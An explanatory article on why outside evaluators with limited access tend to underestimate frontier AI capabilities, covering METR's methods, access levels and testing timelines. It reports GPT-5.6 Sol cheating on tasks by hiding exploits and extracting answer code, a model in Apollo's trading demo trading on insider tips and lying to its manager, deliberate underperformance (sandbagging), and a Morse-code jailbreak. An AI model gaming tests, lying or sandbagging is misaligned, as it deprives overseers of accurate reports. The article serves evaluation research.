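# Underestimation of AI capabilities by external evaluators with limited model access

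## Outside testers of AI models and the methods they use

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, let outside organisations test some of those models, often before release. These organisations, which may be private or governmental, are called external evaluators. They test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network, or carry out long stretches of AI research unsupervised. Governments and the companies use the results when judging what safeguards a model needs.

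If testers lack the time, computing budget, skill or permissions to draw out a model's best work, the score will be lower than a determined user or the developer could get from the same model. Researchers call this under-elicitation. It does the most harm near a safety threshold, where a score that is too low can lead the developer to release a model with weaker safeguards than it needs. External evaluators usually have access to a model only for a short period and through an API, a programming interface that passes text in and out, which is an obvious reason for them to underestimate its capabilities. It is much less clear how much of the shortfall comes from these restrictions and how much from the developers' own staff being better at the work.

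### The main testers

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures how well AI models act on their own. Its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max names two dangers that have shaped much of its testing: AI that automates AI research and development, and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and keeps running outside human control. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others supply access and tokens, the units in which developers count and bill text. Most of the evaluations listed there are partnerships with a developer. METR was able to test the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models without company involvement because anyone can download them.

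Testers who partner with a developer work under a contract. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. The two sides had an informal understanding that this review covered only confidentiality, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But METR warned that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not mistake the exercise for formal oversight. The terms for METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) allowed slightly more transparency. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

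The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. It has no power over releases, and in an early statement of its approach, the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that it "is not a regulator" and is not responsible for release decisions. Its remit is wider than METR's. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of work on more than 30 systems and covers cyber attack skills, chemistry and biology, autonomy, the strength of safeguards, and effects on users such as persuasion and emotional dependence.

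Its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and recently the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, its 2025 mandate covers assessing foreign systems and national security risks such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Developers work with it under voluntary agreements. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The claim about publishing may be too strong,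 since NIST has still posted notices about Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026.

A separate American scheme began with an executive order in June 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the order sets up classified tests of cyber ability and asks participating developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to models that meet a classified standard. The director of the National Security Agency has authority to set that standard and decide which models meet it. Officials finalised the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found a month later that they had not released it.

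Apollo Research specialises in deception by AI systems. For the 2023 AI Safety Summit, it built a simulated trading firm and put a language model in charge of the portfolio. It told the model that insider trading was illegal, then had a simulated colleague pass it an insider tip while another employee warned of bankruptcy. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and often lied about it when its manager asked. The UK institute, which presented the work, stressed that this was a single demonstration, not an estimate of how often models would behave this way in real use. A model that deceives its operators might also underperform on purpose in capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo, too, tests developers' unreleased models by agreement with them.

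So none of the four is entitled to demand access to a model. The newest general commitment is also voluntary. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies had agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight.

### One test from start to finish

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, is a convenient example because METR has described both its general procedure and this run.

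The developer first gives the testers a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one moment in its development. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one with safeguards removed. It also shared the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. A tester can see from this text, for instance, that a model reached a correct answer by finding the answer key.

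Testers next choose a scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and a loop of actions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff try a new model on a small development set of tasks, pick a scaffold, and repair "spurious failures", which are failed runs with an easily fixed cause such as a formatting error. The scaffolds range from ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result, to commercial products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Staff move to a separate, larger test set only after this setup work. The separation guards against overestimation, since tuning a setup on the tasks used for scoring inflates the score.

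METR tests models on over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. It runs every task six times, within limits on tokens and time. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks and some tasks turn out to need fixing.

During scoring, language models and keyword searches flag runs with possible cheating, and several people review them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its ReAct setup. It hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests in one task, and extracted source code that showed the expected answer in another.

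To give the scores a meaning outside the test, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the same tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. With *t* for the human time, one can write the curve as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. (If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% one.) The number does not measure how long an agent can run, and it averages over a lot of unevenness. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at around a third, always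 failed at around a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

METR's estimate from the curve for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. Counting cheating as failure gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust, and it regards any figure above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

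The result then helps determine whether the model has reached a threshold in the developer's safety policy. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, including a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach that level. Given the problems with the time horizon measurement, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company it was evaluating.

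Even without cheating, a model's score depends partly on how it is tested. When METR (2026) moved to a new task suite and new infrastructure in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities METR cares about are getting harder to measure.

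The UK AI Security Institute also uses question sets that a language model grades against experts' rubrics, sessions in which specialists probe a model by hand, and "uplift" studies, which compare people working with a model to people working with ordinary tools such as internet search. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sorts this work into tiers. Automated tests take a few days, and the institute has low confidence that they reach a model's most advanced abilities. A surprising result triggers one to two weeks of further work, some of it manual, and if concern remains, several weeks of expert probing follow. A false negative in the automated tests could therefore mean that nobody runs the slower ones, a weakness the institute names as an open question.

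### Elicitation and depth of access

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its best performance. Testers have four main levers:

- Prompting is the wording of the instructions. A tester might tell the model to run its program against its own checks before submitting.
- The scaffold supplies tools and structure, such as a web browser and a place to keep notes. On SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering problems, the UK institute found that the best outside scaffolds raised average success by almost 40% over a minimal one in late 2024, though the difference has since narrowed.
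- The token budget caps the text a model may process and produce on a task. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a long debugging job fails exactly as a model that could never have finished it.
- Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, for instance a few hundred solved chemistry questions before a chemistry test.

The AI Security Institute acknowledges that it may underestimate the ceiling of models' abilities because it often cannot fine-tune them, does not use the maximum computing power at test time, and does not always build custom scaffolds. A developer could remove the first limit by granting fine-tuning access, but using more computing power and building custom scaffolds also take money and staff time.

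The number of methods a tester can use depends on their level of access to the model. With black-box access, testers can only send questions through an API and read the answers. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning or limited access to the model's internals. For example, a tester might fine-tune a model by uploading training examples to the developer's service, without seeing the model itself. White-box access gives testers full use of the weights (the numbers a model learned in training), the activations (the values it computes while processing a text) and the gradients (how its output would shift if the weights changed). A white-box tester can, for example, train a small "probe" to recognise signs of deception in the activations.

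Evaluators at any of these levels of access can be given a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The public version refuses to troubleshoot a dangerous synthesis and scores zero, while the helpful-only version gives an answer that a chemist can grade. In its *Early lessons*, the AI Security Institute lists such a version and access to fine-tuning among the things evaluators need. It also asks for regular technical discussions with the company staff who know the model best, including about their elicitation techniques and internal results.

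### Whether outsiders should defer to developers

One view is that outside evaluators should defer to developers because developers know their models best.

The strongest argument for leaving measurement to developers is that they are better at it, even if they might be tempted to shade their results. A developer's staff have watched the model through training. They know which tools and formats it learned to work with, where its predecessors failed for silly reasons, and what colleagues get out of it every day. An outside team gets a week or two and spends part of that time debugging the interface. Its errors are likely to be underestimates, because a botched setup seldom makes a model look more able than it is. If the developer reports a higher ability than the outsider, the outsider probably missed something, and publishing the lower figure as an independent finding could reassure people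 who ought to worry. The outsiders' own conduct supports this argument, since the UK institute wants developers' results to calibrate its own, and METR fell back on OpenAI's scores when its own measurement broke down. Giving outsiders more access would not by itself make them skilled. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise among the things evaluators need, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar point from Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. On this view, the remedy for a company's temptation to shade its results is to audit its testing and let it keep doing the measuring.

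Developers may understand their models better than outside testers only because they have more access. A company has the training records, a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, internal test results and months of daily use because it owns the model, and it could share most of these. Much of what looks like expertise is what any competent person would learn in six months with the same access. Comparing the two groups' current scores therefore reveals little about their skill, because they worked under different conditions. Deferring to the company is also circular, because it restricts what outsiders can measure, and its better measurements then become the reason to trust it. Outsiders also have knowledge that developers lack. Government testers can draw on secret information about threats, and METR has tested models from many rival companies with one set of methods. Anthropic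 says it aims to give evaluators deep access to close the gap between their understanding and its own, which implies that access accounts for a good part of that gap.

Those who favour deferring to developers can argue that know-how passes slowly between teams even when nothing is held back, and that money and staff numbers would still differ. Their critics can answer that hardly anyone has tried such open sharing. The two sides disagree about how much of the gap between outsiders' and insiders' results would remain if outsiders had the same model, information, time and budget. Since October 2026, Anthropic has given six METR employees workspace, company equipment and internal tools, which is a step towards testing this. But METR's high-access assessment of the company, published that November, estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and did not compare outsiders' and insiders'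 scores for the same model.

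## Why a failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability

Testing errors tend to produce underestimates because a success is much stronger evidence than a failure. A model that writes a working exploit has shown that it can write exploits of that sort, while a failure shows only that the testers' prompt, tools and token budget did not produce one in that test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a success as a lower bound on what a model can do. It argues that a failure sets no upper bound, because further training, a new scaffold or a different way of using the model could still turn it into a success. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) calls this "a commonplace of AI evaluation".

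Barnett and Thiergart's main example is GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The model at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, bugs that let a program write past the end of its allotted memory. Google's Project Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when given several. A scaffold sits outside the model, so this improvement took design work but no privileged access. Sometimes a different way of prompting is enough. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw nobody noticed until after the system's release.

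Philosophers distinguish competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has an ability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They define the model as the function that takes in a list of tokens and scores each possible next token. They count everything else, including the scaffold and the method of picking tokens from those scores, as test conditions. On this account, a failure may be due to the test conditions and not the model. They allow that a sufficiently elaborate scaffold makes a new model, so the boundary between model and conditions is partly a convention. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that when an academic paper makes a claim about what a model can do without describing how the researchers elicited it, the claim is only about one testing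 configuration.

A passed test can also mislead. Apart from cheating, a model can repeat a memorised solution or guess correctly by luck, and a bug in the scoring program can accept a wrong answer. Testers can usually check for these problems by reading the record of the run. It is much harder to check whether a model that failed would have passed with a prompt nobody tried.

Still, a failed test is some evidence that a model lacks an ability, and its weight depends on how likely the testers were to find the ability if it existed. Suppose testers start at even odds that a model can do a task. A failure lowers the probability to about 9% if their methods would reveal a real ability nine times in ten, but only to about 41% if they would reveal it three times in ten. Barnett and Thiergart object that testers have no principled way to tell how good their elicitation is. A developer's negative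 result deserves more weight than an outsider's to the extent that the developer's methods are better at revealing abilities.

### What repeated failures can establish

Running a test many times guards against bad luck. Suppose that a model succeeds with probability *p* on each try and that the tries are independent. The chance of *n* failures in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To find the largest *p* that would still produce such a run 5% of the time, one solves

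(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n.

The rule is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens. If an AI model fails a test in all 30 tries, the rule puts the upper limit on its success rate at about 10%. The rule is a poor approximation when there are few tries, and the exact formula is more accurate. METR runs each task six times, and six failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 39% on that task, though METR draws its conclusions from all its tasks together.

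Even an upper limit of 10% on the success rate may not be reassuring, because someone who can tell a working exploit from a broken one can keep trying. At a 10% success rate, 30 tries would give at least one success about 96% of the time.

The more serious limitation is that *p* is the success rate of one model in one set-up. If the interface cuts off the model's answers halfway, a thousand failures put the upper limit on *p* at 0.3%, but that limit applies only when answers are cut off. Extra runs make the estimate more precise, but the testers still don't know how often the model would succeed in a better set-up.

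An experiment with small open models shows that the limit may not hold once someone changes the set-up. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families algebra problems in artificial systems, each needing a chain of two to five operations. They selected the problems that a model had failed in all 128 tries, for which the rule gives an upper limit of about 2.3% on the success rate. They then trained the models on single operations only, for 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Afterwards the models could solve 22.6% of the selected problems at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on those was 60%.

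Their explanation is that errors compound over a series of steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, and will probably show no success in 128 tries. Raising the accuracy of each step to 70% raises the probability of completing all five to about 17%. Dangerous tasks often consist of many steps, so a tester could see only failures from a model that needs a modest improvement to succeed.

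Wang and colleagues conclude that the training created a new ability, but other researchers think this sort of training only draws out abilities a model already has. If Wang and colleagues are right, the testers who recorded zero did not miss an ability in the model they tested. But for judging risk, it matters more who could carry out such training, because they would then have a model that solves the problems, whichever explanation is right.

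### METR's three kinds of failure

Testers can't try everything, so they need a rule for deciding which failures show that a model lacks an ability. In 2024 METR published guidelines that sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. The goal was a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, without requiring testers to do all of that work.

A failure counts as spurious only if it has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the model might refuse on ethical grounds, a bug might cut off the instructions, or the agent might do half the job and suggest that someone else finish it. An attentive person with no specialist knowledge should be able to spot such failures. They also tend to recur and to skew results in the same direction.

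Refusals can hide much of a model's ability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss, a model OpenAI was about to release for anyone to download. On one set of written biology questions, the safety-trained version scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. After the team trained away the refusals and gave the model extra training in biology and web browsing, it scored above human experts on the same questions.

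"Real" failures have no obvious fix. For example, a model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept or lose track of information from earlier in a long task. More elicitation might help, but nobody can be confident that it would.

METR's remaining category is the trade-off, a failure that is easy to fix on one task, but only in a way that causes problems on others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would fix this run but cause careless mistakes on other tasks.

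The procedure begins with the best available scaffold and basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions and use its tools properly. On the practice tasks, testers fix or work around every spurious failure and try to reduce other failures by training the model or improving the scaffold. They can stop when they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing.

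Testers move to the final tasks only after this. If a spurious failure occurs there, they can fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the error and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. They still count real failures as failures. They can either fix trade-offs during the final tasks, as they would spurious failures, or make a reasonable attempt to fix them on the practice tasks and accept what remains.

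At the end, the testers write a report and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, meaning that they don't expect another team to do much better on the same tasks. METR did not ask them to rule out every dramatic improvement, since a team that tried a hundred strategies might well find one that worked within a week. METR suggested checking the declarations afterwards by asking another team to beat the score or by comparing the testers' projections with what the model later achieved.

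This standard is sensible, but an outside team without fine-tuning access can honestly declare that it knows of no easy improvement because it has never been able to look for one. METR itself thought that people could probably improve agents much more, especially with access to the model's weights or a more flexible fine-tuning service.

METR acknowledged that it had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and that it had no experimental evidence that the categories were natural or that failures in each would respond to further work as expected. It labelled the whole collection of resources version 0.1, a "beta". It warned that the method could still underestimate a model if testers misclassified fixable failures as real, and could overestimate it if they were too quick to call failures spurious. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month, but conceded that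 correcting failures on the final tasks might take a lot of labour.

### Underestimated relative to whom

No tester can find the most that a model could ever do, whoever uses it. In practice, an estimate is too low if a particular person could get more from the model than the estimate suggests, so whether it is too low depends on the person.

If a helpful-only model scores 40% on a hacking test with good tools and a moderate token budget, that score may overstate what a lone misuser with a public account could do, because that person has to get past the model's refusals and may not know how to build a scaffold. The score may greatly understate what a criminal group that has stolen the weights could do. The group can fine-tune the model on hacking problems, remove any remaining refusals and run it for as long as it can pay for the hardware. The developer's own staff may also get more from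 the same model next year, when they have better scaffolds and training methods. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research that such improvements can be worth as much as five to twenty times more training compute.

The institute uses elicitation partly to imitate attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets a similar standard for developers of general-purpose AI, who can rely on its safety chapter to comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission. The code requires developers to match the tools and scaffolds they expect ordinary users to have, as well as the elicitation abilities of the misusers relevant to each risk.

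Developers don't always show that their efforts to elicit a model's abilities match those of potential attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' policies on whether they justify such a claim. One policy got half marks. It listed prompting, fine-tuning and tools as ways to avoid underestimating a model, but it did not explain why these were enough or connect them to any particular attacker.

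OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is more explicit. Because anyone would be able to download and retrain the model, Wallace and colleagues described an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect harmful training data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They assumed that this attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate the attacker, they used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

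The retrained model did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's "High" risk threshold in both areas. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach that threshold either. This negative result is stronger evidence than most, because the testers probably had better methods than the attackers they were imitating. But it applies only to the methods of 2025, and OpenAI cannot recall downloaded copies if better methods appear.

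The same study shows how unequal effort can distort a comparison. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models or give them the same tools, so, as they acknowledged, they underestimated those models' worst-case capabilities. This probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added. If a company instead put more elicitation effort into a rival's model than into its own, the comparison would understate the risk its own model added, which is the more dangerous error.

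### When a test team's failure limits what attackers can do

Evaluators can draw a firmer conclusion from a failed test if they specify the attacker. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* makes this argument about red teams, the testers who play the attacker. If a red team is at least as capable as the people who might misuse a model and still can't get a dangerous result, those people are unlikely to get one either. Redwood calls this "human-bounding" elicitation because it estimates an upper limit on what human adversaries could achieve with the model.

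The argument depends on how the red team's labour and skills compare with the attackers'. In Redwood's example, the red team consists of 100 full-time contractors and the attackers are lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all the likely terrorists combined and is probably more skilled. It only needs to search better than these attackers would, even if it doesn't discover the model's full potential.

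Barnett and Thiergart accept that such a test could work in principle, but they think it extremely likely that current ones miss important threats or under-elicit the model. They note that testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as fine-tuning or a model without safety training. These advantages disappear if someone steals the weights, and may not exist at all against a state, which can have great resources and specialised experts, and whose actual abilities are classified. A state might not bother with a model well below human level, since its own specialists could do the job more easily, unless the model makes an attack much cheaper or allows it on a new scale.

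The comparison also fails when there is no fixed group to compare the red team with. No red team is more competent than the entire open-source community, which may keep finding better scaffolds and training methods for years after a model's release. Redwood does not think this progress would let a lone terrorist outdo the red team, because the red team can read the same published research. But the team must repeat its tests as methods improve, and a new warning is only useful if the developer can still act on it. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model.

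Redwood treats the model's own behaviour as a separate problem. A red team that outperforms human attackers may still get less from a model than the model would achieve by itself, perhaps because the model works in ways that people wouldn't think of. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training an agent to imitate those experts might make it worse. A model could also underperform on purpose, which calls for different experiments. Redwood therefore proposes "generalization-bounding" elicitation for this case, in which testers try to build a version of the model that behaves at least as dangerously as the real one might in use.

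A skilled outside team testing through an ordinary API can plausibly outdo a lone misuser with the same API, so the team's failure is some evidence that the misuser would fail too. However skilled the team is, it cannot plausibly outdo a thief who has the weights, because the thief can retrain the model and prompting can't replace that. Evaluators need more access before a failed test is useful evidence about what such a thief could do.

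### Splitting the gap between outsiders and developers

A hypothetical example shows how to separate the effects of access and expertise. Two teams test the same model on a 100-point test, each under two conditions, with equal money, staff numbers and computing budgets. "Access" includes the developer's information about the model and the time the developer allows for testing.

| | Outsiders' access | Developer's access |
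|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 40 | 60 |
| Developer's staff | 45 | 70 |

Suppose outside evaluators would ordinarily report a score of 40 and the developer would report 70. If the developer gave the evaluators everything its own staff have and their score rose to 60, access would account for 20 points of the 30-point gap and expertise for the other 10.

One can also count in the opposite order, starting with expertise. With only the outsiders' access, the developer's staff score 45, which is 5 points more than the outsiders, so expertise now accounts for 5 points. Giving the staff their usual access raises their score to 70, so access accounts for 25.

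Both calculations are correct. They differ because access is worth more to the people who know how to use it: 20 points to the outsiders and 25 to the developer's staff. Five of the 30 points appear only when expertise and access come together,

70 − 60 − 45 + 40 = 5

and each method assigns those 5 points to whichever factor it adds last. A fine-tuning service is a simple example. It improves anyone's results somewhat, but the developer's staff may know which training examples work best, and this knowledge is useless to them without the service. One could split the 5 points evenly, giving 22.5 to access and 7.5 to expertise, but that is a convention and not a discovery about the teams.

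The better order depends on the decision. A government considering whether to require deeper access for outside evaluators wants to know how much that access would help the evaluators it already has, so it should count 20 points as the access gap and 10 as the expertise gap. If it instead hired the developer's former staff and left access unchanged, it could expect to gain only 5 points.

Real teams seldom have equal budgets, so part of the difference in their scores may be a resource gap. Suppose the outsiders scored 60 with the developer's access but had less computing power and fewer people, and would have scored 64 with the developer's budget. Then 4 of the remaining 10 points would be a resource gap and 6 would be an expertise gap. Without a test at equal budgets, an observer would wrongly attribute all 10 points to a lack of expertise.

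The usual evidence is the outside evaluators' score of 40 and the developer's score of 70, obtained under different conditions. Given only these scores, the difference in access could explain all of the 30-point gap or none of it.

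## What access outside testers get, and the case against giving more

Developers often don't publish what access outside testers had, or publish it in a form that nobody can compare, so readers often can't judge how much of the gap between outsiders' and developers' scores comes from access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common vocabulary that separates what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

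### Model access, information and time

Outside testers' access to a model ranges from none before release, through black-box and grey-box access, to white-box access. Access also varies widely within each category. For example, a developer that grants only black-box access can still supply a helpful-only version of the model, earlier checkpoints and the raw chain of thought. It can also let testers switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content.

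Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. With these, testers need far fewer samples. Suppose a model gives the correct one-token answer to a question 2% of the time. A tester who can only read answers has a 36% chance of seeing no correct answer in 50 tries, while a tester with log-probabilities can see the 2% figure in a single query. The advantage is smaller on a long task that a model could complete in thousands of different ways.

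Access to information covers the training data, the set-up the company will deploy the model in, the company's own test results, and its safeguards. A tester who learns that the company's staff got a much higher score from the model on a similar test knows to check their own test set-up for faults.

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold suited to the model or rerun tests that failed. The paper assumes that staffing stays constant, so a longer period means more hours of expert work. A developer can grant the extra weeks, but the evaluator has to pay staff to work during them. Some of the benefit that the paper attributes to more time would therefore also depend on evaluators having more resources.

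The three dimensions affect one another. Full internal reports are of little use to a tester who has only three days to read them, and log-probabilities can partly make up for a short test because they give more precise results from fewer runs. But one kind of access can't fully replace another. For example, a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, is very hard to find from the outside, even with the whole training dataset.

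Charnock and colleagues combine the dimensions into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the levels below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, chain of thought and the option to disable classifiers | Fine-tuning, control over sampling, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with the tester's own training objective, full access to classifiers |
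| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, summary statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Tool configurations and sampling settings, detailed methods of internal tests | Contents of datasets, design of the developer's scaffold, full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, when a release decision depends on the result |

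The developer's scaffold design is included only at AL3, alongside gradients and datasets, because companies regard it as valuable intellectual property. But a company could also share the design with black-box testers, which would give them some of its expertise in elicitation.

The paper argues for more access and calls AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today. It contains no experiments and infers the benefits of access largely from other studies. The case for white-box access is strongest for models that might hide their abilities. That case relies on work with open models, because the paper found no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed one.

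### Access in practice

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) collects companies' answers about the most access they had given any outside evaluator before release. The longest period of continuous access was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five at Google DeepMind, and more than five at xAI. OpenAI and xAI had provided a helpful-only model or its equivalent, while Google DeepMind had provided at most black-box access with the safety filters off. None of the three reported letting an evaluator fine-tune the model or see its internals.

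The companies reported these figures themselves, for their best cases, and neither xAI nor Google DeepMind named its evaluators, so readers can't ask the evaluators to confirm the figures. If xAI's answer is accurate, it contradicts Charnock and colleagues, who thought no frontier company had given outsiders more than 20 business days (four weeks) of access. They relied on public information and warned that actual access might differ.

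The recorded testing periods for particular models are mostly much shorter. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, although elsewhere they put the time for Sonnet 4.5 at less than a week. miclchen compiled a wider collection in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using Claude Opus 4.6 to search evaluators' reports and system cards, the documents in which developers describe new models and their safety tests. miclchen then spot-checked the results.

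| Model and release date | Outside tester | Documented period |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access began 7 days before launch |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week, with at least 2–3 days of adversarial testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
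| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days, for two checkpoints |

Many developers don't publish how long testers had access, so these cases may not be typical. But the access periods in all of them were far shorter than the 20 business days in AL1, which Charnock and colleagues describe as the minimum. Even a tester given the helpful-only model and chain of thought that AL1 calls for could get a quarter of that time or less.

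Apollo Research's experience with Opus 4.6 suggests that a lack of time alone can stop an experienced tester from completing an assessment. Apollo received its first checkpoint 12 days before the release and another two days later, but it had less testing time than those dates imply. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. A lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because Apollo specialises in tests for deception.

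The documented periods of outside access to OpenAI's models became shorter, then somewhat longer. The company began recruiting outside experts about seven months before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, and outside testers seem to have worked with versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. In early 2025, METR had only seven days with a checkpoint of GPT-4.5, though it later had three weeks with GPT-5. The early figures aren't directly comparable with the later ones. OpenAI recruited GPT-4's testers to give feedback and probe the model by hand, and the recruitment date doesn't show how long any of them had access to it.

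Even a tester with enough time may not have the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and confirmed the fix through its own red-teaming, but that the UK institute could not properly test the final configuration. That case concerned safeguards, but a late change to the model itself would cause the same problem for a capability test.

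Testers who have to use the public product can face worse problems. In June 2026, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's more capable Mythos 5. Classifiers blocked some of their test prompts and sent others to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who recorded those answers as Fable 5's would underestimate it. Better prompting or scaffolding is a poor substitute for access to a version without the classifiers. Anthropic also required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, which led some evaluators to withhold their private test questions.

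### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice has the most detailed provisions. Its safety chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, requires companies that sign the code to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to the companies' own tests. A company can skip outside testing only if the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

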